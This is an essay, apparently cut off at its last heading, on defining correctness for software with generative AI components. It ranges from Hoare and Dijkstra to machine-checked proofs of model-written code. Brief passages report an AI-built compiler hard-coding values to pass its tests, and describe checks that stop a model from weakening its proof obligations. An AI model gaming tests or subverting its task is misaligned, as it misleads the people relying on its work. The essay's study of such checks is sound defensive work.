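# What "correct" should mean for software with generative AI components

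## How software correctness was defined, and what a generative component changes

In software engineering, a program is correct when it meets its specification, which states the outputs it may give for each input. Programmers have used some version of this idea since the 1940s, and a branch of mathematics is devoted to proving that particular programs are correct. The definition suits a sorting routine or a payroll calculation, where someone can write down the right answer in advance.

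The classical definition of correctness, that a program meets its specification, is harder to apply to large language models. Companies now build these models into running systems, where they answer customers, summarise records or choose the next action. A model used this way is a generative component, meaning a part that produces its output by sampling from learned probabilities. It can give different outputs for the same input, many outputs may be equally good, and usually nobody has written a full specification. Engineers and researchers disagree about what "correct" should mean for such a component. Some keep the classical definition and ask for proof that the component meets a specification. Others ask whether the system is good enough for its purpose, whether it fails less often than a stated rate, or whether surrounding software keeps it within enforced limits. Some of these positions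 reject the classical definition, but all four borrow from it.

### The classical definition

*Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces the study of program correctness back to Alan Turing, who asked in 1949 how one can check a routine "in the sense of making sure that it is right". Turing proposed that the programmer write down definite assertions about the program's state at chosen points. A checker could then confirm them one by one, and the correctness of the whole program would follow. Robert Floyd turned this into a formal method for flowcharts in 1967. Two years later Tony Hoare did the same for programs written as text, with a notation still in use.

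A Hoare triple has the form {P} C {Q}. C is a piece of code, P is a condition on the state before it runs (the precondition), and Q is a condition on the state afterwards (the postcondition). The triple means that if P holds when C starts, Q will hold when C finishes. Hoare's own example divides one whole number, x, by another, y, using only subtraction:

```
r := x
q := 0
while y ≤ r do r := r − y; q := q + 1
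```

The postcondition is that x = r + y·q and r < y, so q is the quotient and r is the remainder. When the program divides 17 by 5, r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and then 2, while q rises from 0 to 3. The program then stops because 2 is less than 5.

Hoare's proof covers every pair of numbers, while running the program on 17 and 5 checks only that pair. The proof relies on the equation x = r + y·q. The equation holds after the first two lines, which set r to x and q to zero. Each pass through the loop subtracts y from r and adds one to q, which leaves r + y·q unchanged. So the equation still holds when the loop ends, which happens only when r < y. Programmers call an equation that stays true after every pass a loop invariant, and finding one is usually the hard part of the proof.

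When y is zero, subtracting it never reduces r, so the program runs forever. The triple is still true because it concerns only runs that finish. This weaker property, called partial correctness, means that every run that finishes gives an acceptable result. Total correctness also requires every run to finish. The division program is totally correct only under the precondition y > 0, because r then decreases on every pass and cannot fall below zero. Turing had already asked for evidence of termination in 1949, in the form of a quantity that keeps decreasing until the machine stops.

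Sets can express the same idea without any program text. A specification S is a relation, meaning a set of input-output pairs. The acceptable set S(x) contains every output that counts as right for the input x, and C(x) contains every output the program can give on x. The program is correct if, for every input x that S covers, it finishes and C(x) is a subset of S(x), so the specification allows every output the program can give. Meyer and Weber (2025), in *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics*, build a theory of programming this way. They treat programs and specifications as the same kind of object, a relation together with a set, and define correctness with the ordinary subset operator. They checked all their theorems with a proof assistant.

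Verification checks that software meets its specification. Proof is its strongest form, and testing is a weaker one. Validation checks that both the software and the specification serve the need they were made for. For 18 divided by 5, the program gives 3. Someone who wanted the result rounded to the nearest whole number would need 4, but Hoare's proof would still be sound. In their essay *tl;dr*, Kang and Shaw (2024), software engineering researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that program verification can show that code and a formal specification agree, but not that the specification captures what the client had in mind.

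### Specifications with several right answers

The classical definition still applies when a program can answer the same question in two ways, because S(x) is a set and can have more than one member.

*Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (Dijkstra, 1975) describes programs built from guarded commands, which are instructions preceded by a condition, called a guard. A program offers several of these together, and the machine may execute any one whose guard is true, choosing arbitrarily if there is more than one. Dijkstra's first example sets m to the larger of x and y: if x ≥ y, set m to x; if y ≥ x, set m to y. When x and y are equal, the machine may execute either command, and m gets the same value.

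A later example in the paper leaves even the result open. The program must find the position of a maximum value in a list. Given the values 3, 7 and 7, and counting positions from zero, it may stop at position 1 or position 2. Both answers satisfy the specification, so the program is correct even if two runs give different answers.

Dijkstra's definition of success keeps this rigorous. The weakest precondition of a program, for a desired result, is the loosest condition on the starting state that guarantees the program will finish with that result. For a choice among guarded commands, the definition requires that at least one guard be true and that every command with a true guard lead to an acceptable state, so it is not enough that one of the possible choices would succeed. On the values 3, 7 and 7, the program guarantees "position 1 or position 2" without guaranteeing either position by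 itself, which a deterministic program cannot do.

A definition of correctness should say that every possible output must be acceptable, because formulas that work for deterministic programs can lose this requirement. *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhacements* (2016) in effect characterises a program as correct if, for each input the specification covers, at least one of the program's possible outputs is one the specification allows. If the program has only one output per input, this means that all its outputs are acceptable. But a program with a hundred possible outputs for an input would pass even if ninety-nine of them were wrong. *A Denotational Engineering of Programming Languages* (2019) has a theorem that total correctness is partial correctness plus a defined final state, but limits it to deterministic programs. The distinction between some outputs and every output also matters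 for language models, since one that can get a task right may not do so every time.

*Logic + control* (2011) distinguishes correctness from its converse, completeness, for logic programs, which typically produce many results. A program is correct if all its results agree with the specification, and complete if it produces all the results the specification requires. Dijkstra's maximum-finder is both, since it can reach every permissible position. For most uses of a generative component, only correctness matters; a customer-service system, for example, doesn't need to be able to write every possible polite reply.

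Dijkstra admitted to "considerable mental resistance" before taking nondeterministic programs seriously. On the hardware of the day, a program that behaved differently on a second run was a strong sign of a broken machine. Many engineers feel a similar resistance to language models. The classical definition does not count variation between runs as a fault in itself, though whether it is one is a separate question with its own evidence. Dijkstra's theory leaves out how often each choice comes up, because the programmer had already made sure that every choice was acceptable.

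### The world and the machine

The subset test checks software against a specification but doesn't check the specification itself. Michael Jackson, a British software engineer, was concerned with where a good specification comes from. In *Software Requirements & Specifications*, Jackson (1995) wrote that to develop software is "to build a Machine, simply by describing it". People find out whether the machine was worth building by looking at the parts of the world that affect it and that it affects.

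Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the distinction its exact form. A requirement is a statement of what people want to be true in the world once the system is in use. It need not mention the computer at all. A specification is narrower. It covers only what the machine and the world share, such as sensor readings and switch settings. To get from one to the other, engineers need facts about the world, which Jackson calls environment assertions and which hold whatever the machine does. The rule that ties the three together is

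E, S ⊢ R

It must be possible to deduce the requirement R from the environment assertions E and the specification S alone.

Jackson's running example is a lift. People want the car to stop level with the floor, but the software has no direct access to the car's position. It can only read a sensor and switch a motor. Two facts about the lift connect these to the car's position: the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. Software that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will leave the car a quarter of an inch low, which is acceptable. If wear in the machinery increases the stopping distance to 12 inches, the car overshoots by 3.75 inches and passengers trip, even though the software still meets its specification.

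Something like this happened to Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993. Pilots want spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift) and reverse thrust as soon as the aircraft is on the ground, and designers want to prevent both from activating by mistake in the air. No sensor directly detects that an aircraft is on the ground, so the designers used stand-ins. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the spoilers would extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms each, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers depended on the shock absorbers alone.

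The crew had been warned of windshear, a sudden change in wind, and had added about 20 knots to their approach speed. They also had a strong tailwind, and they banked slightly to the right against the crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the runway. The left gear did not take enough weight until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds the pilots thought they were down and tried to brake, but the conditions used to detect that the aircraft was on the ground were not met, and the pilots could not override them. The remaining 1,275 metres of wet runway were too short to stop in, and the aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and struck an embankment 90 metres further on. One passenger and one of the pilots died.

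In Jackson's terms, the environment assertion was false. The designers had assumed that an aircraft on the ground would compress both shock absorbers or spin up both sets of wheels, but this one landed fast, lightly and unevenly on a wet runway and did neither in time. Nothing in the findings suggests that the software departed from its intended logic.

Kang and Shaw use the accident to make this point, but they simplify the record. They attribute the delay in reverse thrust to aquaplaning, in which the wheels slide on a film of water instead of turning, but the condition for reverse thrust did not depend on wheel speed. Aquaplaning did weaken the braking, and the wheel brakes, which needed the wheels to be turning, began to work only about four seconds after the left gear touched down. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw attributed the accident to the crew's decisions,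 above all the decision to continue landing too fast, too far along the runway and with too much tailwind when they could still have gone around. It also found that the aircraft's design affected the crew's actions, and recommended that the manufacturer look into an emergency override. The accident is therefore good evidence that software can conform to its specification and still contribute to deaths, but not that software was the main cause here.

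Jackson (2004), in *Problem Structure and Dependable Architecture*, lists four places where a system can go wrong. Its builders may misunderstand the requirement, rely on properties that the world doesn't have, specify the wrong behaviour at the interface, or make a mistake inside the machine. Proving code against a specification addresses only the last of these. Kang and Shaw cite a 2007 National Academies study that traced only 3% of software accidents to bugs in the software, and the rest to poorly understood requirements and usability problems. Everyday faults may divide quite differently from those that cause accidents, but the figure is a reason not to equate a verified program with a safe one.

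### What comes with a generative component

Suppose an online shop uses an assistant that runs on a language model to handle refund requests sent by email. The assistant reads each email and the order record, decides whether to grant the refund, and writes the reply. If it grants the refund, it also instructs the payment system to pay. Under the shop's written policy, customers get a full refund for unused goods returned within 30 days of delivery and for faulty goods within a year, but never more than they paid. The requirement is that customers who are owed money get it, others don't, and both understand why.

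Jackson's problem already arises in this example. The 30-day rule depends on the delivery date in the order record. If a courier marks a parcel as delivered but leaves it with a neighbour who forgets about it for a month, an assistant that applies the rule without error will turn away a customer who received it yesterday. Any software would do the same, but the language model adds four more complications.

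The model gives each email a probability distribution over replies. It builds its text from small pieces called tokens, drawing each one according to probabilities that cover its whole vocabulary. In the standard design none of those probabilities is exactly zero, although operators often cut off the least likely tokens. C(x), the set of possible outputs, is therefore enormous, and for practically any email it includes replies that no shop would want to send. Dijkstra's programmer checks every branch before leaving a choice open, so Dijkstra could ignore how often each branch is taken. Nobody has checked all the replies the model could produce, so the main thing to find out is how often it produces bad ones.

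The acceptable set is also large, and nobody has listed it. For the division program, S(x) has one member, and for the maximum-finder, a single line of logic describes the set. Thousands of replies would be decent answers to a customer who writes that a blender "sort of stopped", and no formula picks them out. People can still judge a particular reply, but then the judge, whether a person, a test or another model, becomes part of the definition of correctness and can be wrong.

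The specification is also incomplete. The policy fixes dates and amounts, but nobody has written a rule for the customer who returns a coat on day 32 after a week in hospital, or for how apologetic a refusal should be. Kang and Shaw argue that this gap is close to the reason for using such models, because developers who could specify precisely what they wanted wouldn't need one. Their argument seems right for setting the tone of a letter or interpreting a vague complaint, but it is less convincing for the 30-day limit, which a few lines of ordinary code can check. Most real uses mix the two kinds of task.

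Finally, the behaviour shifts when the company that supplies the model retrains or replaces it, so the same email under the same instructions now has a different distribution of replies. Kang and Shaw note that an update is not guaranteed to preserve the old behaviour, or even to strictly improve performance. If the shop tested its assistant in March and the supplier changed the model in April, the test results are good evidence about the old model but may not hold for the new one.

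### Is any of this new?

Kang and Shaw reply that conventional software has all of these features to some degree. Any system with physical parts is nondeterministic, and any system that deals with people receives unpredictable inputs. Cloud services change without notice when their owners release a new version. Many systems embedded in organisations have never had a precise specification, and people judge them by whether they do the job. The complaint that nobody can see inside a language model also has a precedent, since most developers use components whose code they cannot obtain and would not have time to read. Engineers have long built reliable systems out of unreliable parts, using redundancy, run-time checks and fault tolerance.

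A more recent case supports their side. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) describes how the security company CrowdStrike brought down 8.5 million Windows systems in July 2024 by sending its customers a flawed configuration file. The company first explained, in essence, that it had validated its last code release in February and had sent out only data since. No language model was involved, yet a supposedly fixed program behaved differently overnight because something other than its code had changed.

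This shows that software engineering had no clean notion of correctness even before language models. But "to some degree" covers an important difference in where the uncertainty comes from. In the lift and the airliner, it comes from outside the code, from machinery, weather and people. An engineer can prove what the code will do for each combination of sensor readings, and then argue separately about the world outside it. In the refund assistant, the uncertainty is inside the component that makes the decision. Even if the email, the order record and the policy are all exactly as expected, the component could still do more than one thing.

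Kang and Shaw concede part of this. They write that successful software services are predictable, reusable and reliable, and that the language models of 2024 were none of these without extra engineering. Their example is a model that writes dependable Python but makes mistakes in a less common language such as Lua. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the example may be out of date, but the underlying point still holds because a better model still draws its outputs from a probability distribution.

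Two years later Shaw went further and called the statistical basis of language models different in kind from the older nondeterminism of physical devices and varying inputs. Shaw describes their results as "probably approximately correct", a phrase from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, and concludes that any assurance about them can only be probabilistic. That looks right for the model alone, but it does not follow for a whole system, because ordinary code around the model can still carry ordinary guarantees. For example, a check that blocks any payment above the purchase price works the same way whatever the model outputs.

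### Generated code is a different case

Generated code and generative components need separate treatment, though discussions of AI and correctness often conflate them. Generated code stays fixed after a model writes it. If a language model had written the three-line division program, Hoare's proof would still apply, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the program. Reviewers can check generated code once, before it runs, with every tool they would use on a colleague's work. A generative component produces a new output for each input, so reviewers have no finished text to approve in advance.

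This difference changes how much harm an error does. Kang and Shaw describe a veteran PHP programmer's experience with Copilot, a tool that suggests the next lines of a program. The programmer accepted about half of the suggestions unchanged and another 20% with some editing, and found the remaining 30% useless. These figures are one person's estimate from 2024, and current tools do far better. The tool was worth having even with a 30% failure rate, because the programmer saw the bad suggestions before they took effect and ignored them. A refund assistant that failed as often, with nobody checking its decisions, would send the wrong decision to three customers in ten.

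The shop could use a model either to write a refund program or to decide each refund directly. If the model wrote the program, staff could review and test it before installing it, and no model would be involved when an email arrives. The shop could then verify, in the classical sense, how the program treats dates and amounts. But the program would handle a phrase like "sort of stopped" poorly, so the shop might prefer to have the model decide each case.

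An agent that writes a short script to answer a request and runs it immediately is a borderline case. It produces code, but nobody examines the script before it runs, so for the purposes of correctness the system contains a generative component. The useful test is whether the output, code or otherwise, is checked before it takes effect.

### Three readings of "correct"

The classical definition of correctness can become at least three different requirements when a component samples a new output each time it runs. In what follows, p(y | x) is the probability that the component gives output y on input x.

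The strictest reading, *every-output*, requires that for every input x in the intended use, every y with p(y | x) > 0 belongs to S(x). This is the same subset test as before, with Dijkstra's requirement that it hold for every branch. A language model alone will almost never pass it for a nontrivial S, because the model gives unacceptable outputs tiny but nonzero probabilities. A system built around the model can pass if S is less demanding. For example, if S requires only that no refund exceed the purchase price, the payment check is enough.

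The *probability* reading requires the output to be acceptable with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small, agreed failure rate. If ε is one in a thousand and the shop handles 10,000 emails a month, it accepts up to ten wrong decisions a month on average. The classical tradition also includes this kind of reasoning, and Apt and Olderog cover the verification of probabilistic programs in their history of Hoare's logic. A probabilistic program's coin tosses are written in its text, so one can calculate with them, but a language model's probabilities come from billions of numerical parameters. In practice, people estimate ε by sampling.

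The probability reading also leaves open whether the limit applies to each input separately or to the average over all inputs. Suppose 1% of emails are in Welsh, and the assistant gets all of those wrong and everything else right. Its average failure rate is 1%, which meets a limit of ε = 0.01, but every customer who writes in Welsh gets a bad answer. The average also depends on the mix of emails, so it can worsen if a marketing campaign brings in more Welsh emails, even when the component hasn't changed.

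The *expected-harm* reading weights each error by the harm it does. Let h(x, y) be the harm that output y does on input x. The average of h, over the inputs and the component's own randomness, must stay below a bound B. For example, if one assistant makes a mistake on 2% of emails and each mistake costs £10, its expected harm is 20p per email. If another makes a mistake on only 0.1% of emails but each costs £1,000, its expected harm is £1 per email. If the shop limits the average failure rate to 1%, only the second assistant is acceptable, but if it limits expected harm to 50p per email, only the first is.

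The three readings are closely related mathematically. If h is 1 for an unacceptable output and 0 for an acceptable one, expected harm is the average failure rate. If ε is zero for every input, the probability reading becomes the every-output reading. The readings differ much more in the judgments people must make to use them. For the every-output and probability readings, somebody has to decide which outputs are acceptable. Expected harm requires somebody to put a number on how bad each kind of mistake is, and so decide, for instance, whether wrongly refusing £40 to an honest customer is worse than wrongly paying £40 to a cheat.

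A bound on average harm also permits rare but severe failures. Suppose an assistant works perfectly except on one email in a million, where it does £400,000 of damage. Its expected harm is 40p per email, which is under the 50p bound. A large retailer might accept that risk, but it would be foolish for a small shop that could not survive the loss.

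## Correct means proved to meet a specification

Some computer scientists would keep the classical definition unchanged. Someone writes down what the software must do, and nobody uses it until a machine has checked a proof that it does. They think proof is more necessary now that language models write much of the code, quickly and fluently but sometimes incorrectly. They also think proof is becoming easier, because the models can write the proofs too.

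### Small error rates in large systems

In *AI for software engineering*, Bertrand Meyer (2025) thinks software tolerates errors less well than the fields where statistical AI first did well, because its parts depend on each other. A tool that reads X-rays only has to be wrong less often than doctors, and a translation with a few mistakes is far better than a page of Korean the reader can't decipher. For software, Meyer uses a calculation that Dijkstra made in 1970. If a system has N modules, and each is correct with probability p independently of the others, the whole system is correct with probability p^N. If p is 99.9%, that probability is 37% for a thousand modules and below 1% for five thousand.

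The same arithmetic applies to a component that does a task in steps. If an assistant needs 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets all 20 right about 82% of the time (0.99^20). If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, that rises to 98%.

These figures assume that errors are independent, but often they aren't. A single misreading of the task can spoil several steps at once, which concentrates the errors in fewer runs. With 20 steps, the true share of error-free runs could be anywhere from 80%, if no run has more than one error, to 99%, if any run with an error has one at every step. For Meyer's thousand modules the range is zero to 99.9%, so the 37% is an illustration, not a forecast. Meyer also writes that there are two kinds of program, "a program that works; and a useless program", but concedes that programs ship with features that don't quite work. It is safer to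 conclude that an error rate that is tolerable in one part may be intolerable in a system with thousands of parts.

Meyer asks for proof in acute systems, whose failure could be a catastrophe, and in the many business systems that fall between these and casual software. Casual software, such as a script that plans a dance club's evenings, is exempt because it can misbehave without much harm. The demand is contested for the middle group. Shaw, for instance, thinks formal correctness is the wrong goal for most of it.

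Mark Seemann, a software consultant, defended correctness for this middle group on the ploeh blog in March 2026. A team that built reports for decision makers told him that if a bug reached production, they would fix it. The organisation's chief data architect was livid, because he had just had to explain to the board why the reports had counted something twice for months. Nobody had noticed the error because nothing had crashed, and the organisation used those figures to budget how many people a programme could accept. In one of Seemann's pricing examples, a business customer's representative spent days checking line by line that one component calculated every discount correctly.

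Seemann concedes that "correctness is not all", because clients often don't know what they want until they see something. He also thinks it is unwise to use language models to build software where correctness is critical. His examples are good evidence that ordinary businesses need correct software, but they don't show that proof is the way to get it.

### Code that nobody reads

Programmers usually catch mistakes in generated code by reading it. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, argues that they are giving this up. De Moura created Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, so he has a stake in the answer. The essay quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who accepts every change a model proposes and says, "I don't read the diffs anymore." Even careful code review can miss serious bugs, as it did for two years with Heartbleed,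 a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that exposed the private communications of millions of people.

Testing has a different weakness, because an author can fit the code to the tests. De Moura's example is a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with a team of AI agents. It contained hard-coded values that satisfied its test suite. A proof covers every input, so there is no list of test cases to fit. De Moura goes too far in writing that a proof "cannot be gamed", because a model can still exploit a specification that requires too little.

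A compiler is supposed to preserve the meaning of a program, and if it doesn't, it has a bug. A language model comes with no such guarantee. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* therefore rejects the comparison between the two, which people who are relaxed about unread code often make because hardly any programmer checks a compiler's output either. In the article's test, three leading models of the time were asked to translate a one-line C function, which adds one to a number, into Python. All three gave the same natural answer, and none pointed out that it changes the meaning. In C, the result is undefined if the number is already the largest its type can hold, whereas in Python the number gets bigger. Because the models agreed, taking a vote among them would not have revealed the problem.

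### An unreliable author and a reliable checker

The proposed remedy separates writing a program from checking it. A person writes or approves a formal specification. A tool turns the specification into proof obligations, statements that must be true for the program to be correct. The model then writes the program and tries to prove each obligation, and a checker examines the result. The program goes into use only if it passes; otherwise, the checker reports which obligation failed and the model tries again.

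Checkers differ in how much of the proof the model must supply. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, lets the model supply hints such as loop invariants, and an automated solver fills in the rest. Lean requires a complete proof, and its kernel, a program only a few thousand lines long, checks every inference. People have to trust the kernel, but not the model or any of the tools that helped it write the proof.

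The model must also be unable to change what it has to prove. *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) describes software that, before each check, regenerates the obligations from the human's specification and confirms that they appear word for word in the model's file. The software also searches the file for commands such as "assume", which let a Dafny author skip a proof.

With those precautions, an unreliable author wastes time but does no harm to the proved property. Suppose a model produces a right program, with a complete proof, only once in 100 attempts. If the checker never accepts a false proof, the shop may wait through 100 attempts, but the program it accepts will be right. Now suppose the shop relies instead on a test suite that 5% of wrong programs pass. In 10,000 attempts, the model produces 100 right programs, which pass, and 9,900 wrong ones, of which 495 pass, so only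 about one accepted program in six is right. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) use two AI provers on production cryptographic code without needing to trust either, because the Lean kernel checks every proof.

Proof also addresses Meyer's worry that errors compound across modules. A proved property has no error rate to multiply, so a thousand proved modules are as safe as one, provided that their specifications are compatible.

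The best-known example is lean-zip. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean Focused Research Organization, had Claude, a general-purpose model, convert the widely used compression library zlib into Lean. Claude wrote a readable version, ran it against the library's existing tests, and then stated and proved theorems about it. The main theorem is that

decompress(compress(d, level)) = d

for every sequence of bytes d smaller than one gibibyte (about a billion bytes) and every compression level. De Moura calls the size limit an artefact of how Claude constructed the proof, and a version that Lean (2026) presented in June lets the user choose the maximum. The theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be any smaller than the original, but it does rule out losing a customer's data.

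Senjak (2018) had already proved a round trip of this kind for Deflate, the format zlib uses, in a doctoral thesis, but now a general-purpose model did the work with little human guidance. Agents have since rewritten lean-zip repeatedly to make it faster, with Lean rechecking the proof after each change. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, reports that lean-zip compressed a 212 MB collection of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 for a Rust implementation, although other libraries were faster still. Gopinathan (2026), in *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, applied the method to assembly code that few people would want to read. The agents' 1,053-line program for a children's counting game beat the human speed record, and a single Lean theorem covers every byte it prints.

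The largest test has come from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read before judging it. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) logged 175,187 modules, all of which passed. Lean's check removed the need to rely on each module probably being right. Even if each had a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the rest, the chance that all were right would have been about one in 10^76.

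### One permitted output or many

Classical specifications often permit more than one output, as Dijkstra's does for a list that contains its largest value twice. Henniger and colleagues think this is too permissive when a language model chooses the output, because the model might misread the specification or deliberately subvert its task. Their language, Djinnlang, therefore accepts a function only if its specification permits exactly one output for each input.

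The model has to prove this as well. Let q(x, o) mean that the specification permits output o on input x. For every valid x, the model must prove that

if q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂), then o₁ = o₂,

and that at least one permitted output exists. A function that returns the largest value in a list passes, because 3, 7, 7 has only one largest value. A function that returns its position fails until the programmer adds a rule such as "take the leftmost". Programmers can still write relations that permit many outputs, but only as building blocks. For instance, a Sudoku puzzle may have several solutions, so the Djinnlang specification asks for the one that comes first in numerical order.

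Requiring proof exposes rules that the specification's author forgot. When Henniger and colleagues specified Djinnlang's own compiler, they found four bugs in their draft because each left an obligation that no one could prove. After they corrected the draft, GPT-6 Astra proved all 2,106 obligations in a single run. In a separate trial on three smaller programs, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each proved all 256 obligations. But the process can be slow and expensive. Claude took more than six hours and an estimated $236 of computing to turn 81 lines of specification into a compression program.

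A looser approach suits people who can't say exactly what they want. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, treat a user's intent as a set of acceptable programs. Someone who asks for a file at a certain location may not mention who should own it, and may not care. Their system, Astrogator, translates the request into a formal language close to English, so the user can confirm it, and then checks the generated code against the confirmed version. On 21 system administration tasks, it verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. But the formal request usually permits more programs than the user would, so a program can pass and still be wrong on a detail the user didn't mention.

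Djinnlang closes that gap by requiring someone to decide every detail, which is worth the effort for a payment calculation. The requirement makes little sense for prose, and Henniger and colleagues suggest relaxing it for things like the wording of an error message.

### Two older objections

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs about programs do not deserve the trust people place in mathematics. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, explaining it to each other, simplifying it and using the result elsewhere, which also exposes errors. They argued that proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody will do this, so these proofs give little reason for belief.

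A machine can now do the reading, as the usual reply goes, but people then have to trust the checker. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, puts the reply as "You just check it." Benjamin Friedman, in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Checkers can also have bugs, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found many in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers as AI models became good at finding them.

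Experts had vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof appeared, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Dozens of people independently compiled the library, and several checkers, written separately and in different programming languages, accepted the proof. One of them, Breitner's con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. The social process concerned the statement and the checkers, which are short enough for people to study.

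That answer to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis works better for mathematics than for everyday software. The Riemann Hypothesis fits on one line, and mathematicians have studied it for more than 160 years. A shop's refund specification might have only two readers, and they may not both check it carefully.

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), James Fetzer objected that a proof is about an abstract machine, while a running program is a process in a physical one. He argued that logic alone cannot guarantee what a physical object will do, so people have to find out by observation.

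Two recent results support Fetzer's argument. In the Djinnlang trial, Astra's first compression program passed every proof but crashed after about a tenth of a second on each of the three test files. It ran out of stack, the memory a program uses to keep track of unfinished function calls, and the proof did not cover that limit. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan had Claude test lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs. In 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the unverified C++ code that every Lean program relies on. If a program tried to allocate a block of memory whose size was close to the largest number the machine can represent, the size calculation wrapped round to 23 bytes, and the program could then write far past the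 end of the block. Claude also found that a 156-byte file could crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

Defenders of proof can accept this. In Jackson's terms, the belief that the machine runs the language as defined is an environment assertion, like the lift's stopping distance, and somebody has to check it by means other than proof. Proof still narrows the search for bugs, and both bugs Gopinathan reports were in code that no proof covered.

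### Where proof runs out

Every method in this section needs a formal description of which outputs are acceptable. Engineers can use that description to verify generated code once, for all inputs, before it runs. They can also use it to check each output of a live model before releasing it. For example, a few lines of ordinary code will block every wrong Sudoku grid an unreliable model produces, though if the model produces only wrong grids, none will get through.

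Nobody has a formal specification of a considerate letter. Even if someone wrote one, a language model alone would almost never meet it on every output, so proving the model correct would almost always be impossible.

The refund assistant has parts on both sides of this line. The shop's policy on dates and amounts could start as a short specification:

```
refund = price   if unused and days since delivery ≤ 30
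refund = price   if faulty and days since delivery ≤ 365
refund = 0       otherwise
```

A model could write the program and prove that it follows these rules for every order. Proving only that no refund exceeds what the customer paid would be much weaker, since a program that never refunded anybody would pass. Because Djinnlang requires a single output, the shop would also have had to think harder about its written policy. If a customer paid £40 for a coat and £5 for delivery, a "full refund" could mean either £40 or £45, since neither is more than the customer paid. The specification above sets the refund at £40, and somebody at the shop should decide whether that is what the shop wants.

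The proof takes the value of "faulty" as given, but in practice a language model sets that value by reading an email about, say, a blender that "sort of stopped". If the model's errors change the outcome for one email in a hundred, the verified program will make the wrong decision in those cases while still meeting its specification.

Proving only part of a system correct is still useful. Suppose that handling a refund takes 20 steps, each right 99% of the time, and that the shop replaces 15 of them with proved code. If errors are independent, the chance of getting every step right rises from 82% to 95%, and the remaining risk comes from the five steps where a model interprets or writes English. The shop can prove that the program calculates the right amount, and ordinary code can insert that amount into the reply. But the shop can't prove that the customer will understand the decision, which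 was part of the requirement.

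## Correct means fit for its purpose

A shop that has proved its refund calculation correct may still have a refund assistant that confuses its customers. Mary Shaw's account of correctness starts with the people who use the software. Shaw once designed programming languages that supported formal verification, but by the late 1990s had come to put fitness for purpose ahead of correctness. On this view, software is acceptable when people have good enough reason to believe that it will do its job in the setting where they use it. A proof is one such reason, but Shaw thinks that for most software it isn't worth the effort.

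### Credentials instead of specifications

Shaw's argument began with doubts about specifications. *Truth vs. knowledge* (Shaw, 1996) described a conventional doctrine that specifications are sufficient, complete, static and homogeneous, meaning that one document in one notation covers everything anyone needs to know about a component and never changes. The doctrine often fails for practical software. Speed or security may matter as much as function, and engineers can't always identify every relevant property in advance. Even if they could, a full specification might cost too much to write.

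Careful documentation can still leave out something important. *Myths and Mythconceptions* (Shaw, 2021) describes three components that were designed for reuse but would not work together. Their developers had not thought to mention that each one took control of the main event loop, the part of a program that waits for events and determines what runs next.

Shaw would replace the specification with a credential, a record of what people know about a component so far, how sure they are, and how they know it. Shaw's 2026 keynote, which draws on the 1996 paper and on a 2007 workshop paper with Christopher Scaffidi, gives each entry four parts:

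⟨attribute, value, credibility, provenance⟩

The attribute is a property, such as response time. Credibility is the degree of confidence in the value, and provenance is its source, which might be a requirement, a measurement, a proof or an expert's judgment. In one of Shaw's examples, the requirement is a response within 10 milliseconds 90% of the time. A benchmark gives 8 ± 2 milliseconds, with high credibility, while observation gives 9 ± 5 milliseconds, with low credibility. The credential keeps all three entries, so a reader can see that the software appears to meet the requirement in the benchmark but might not in actual use.

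The refund shop's credential might begin like this:

| Attribute | Value | Credibility | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund is no more than the price | always | high | proof |
| Decision follows the policy | at least 99% of emails | firm | requirement |
| Decision follows the policy | 992 of 1,000 emails | high | test in March |
| Customers understand the reply | most do | low | opinion of two staff |

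If the supplier replaces the model in April, the shop should give the March test less credibility. The proof about the refund limit still holds because it concerns ordinary code. Shaw calls credentials nonmonotonic, meaning that new information can reduce what people are entitled to believe as well as add to it.

### How good is good enough

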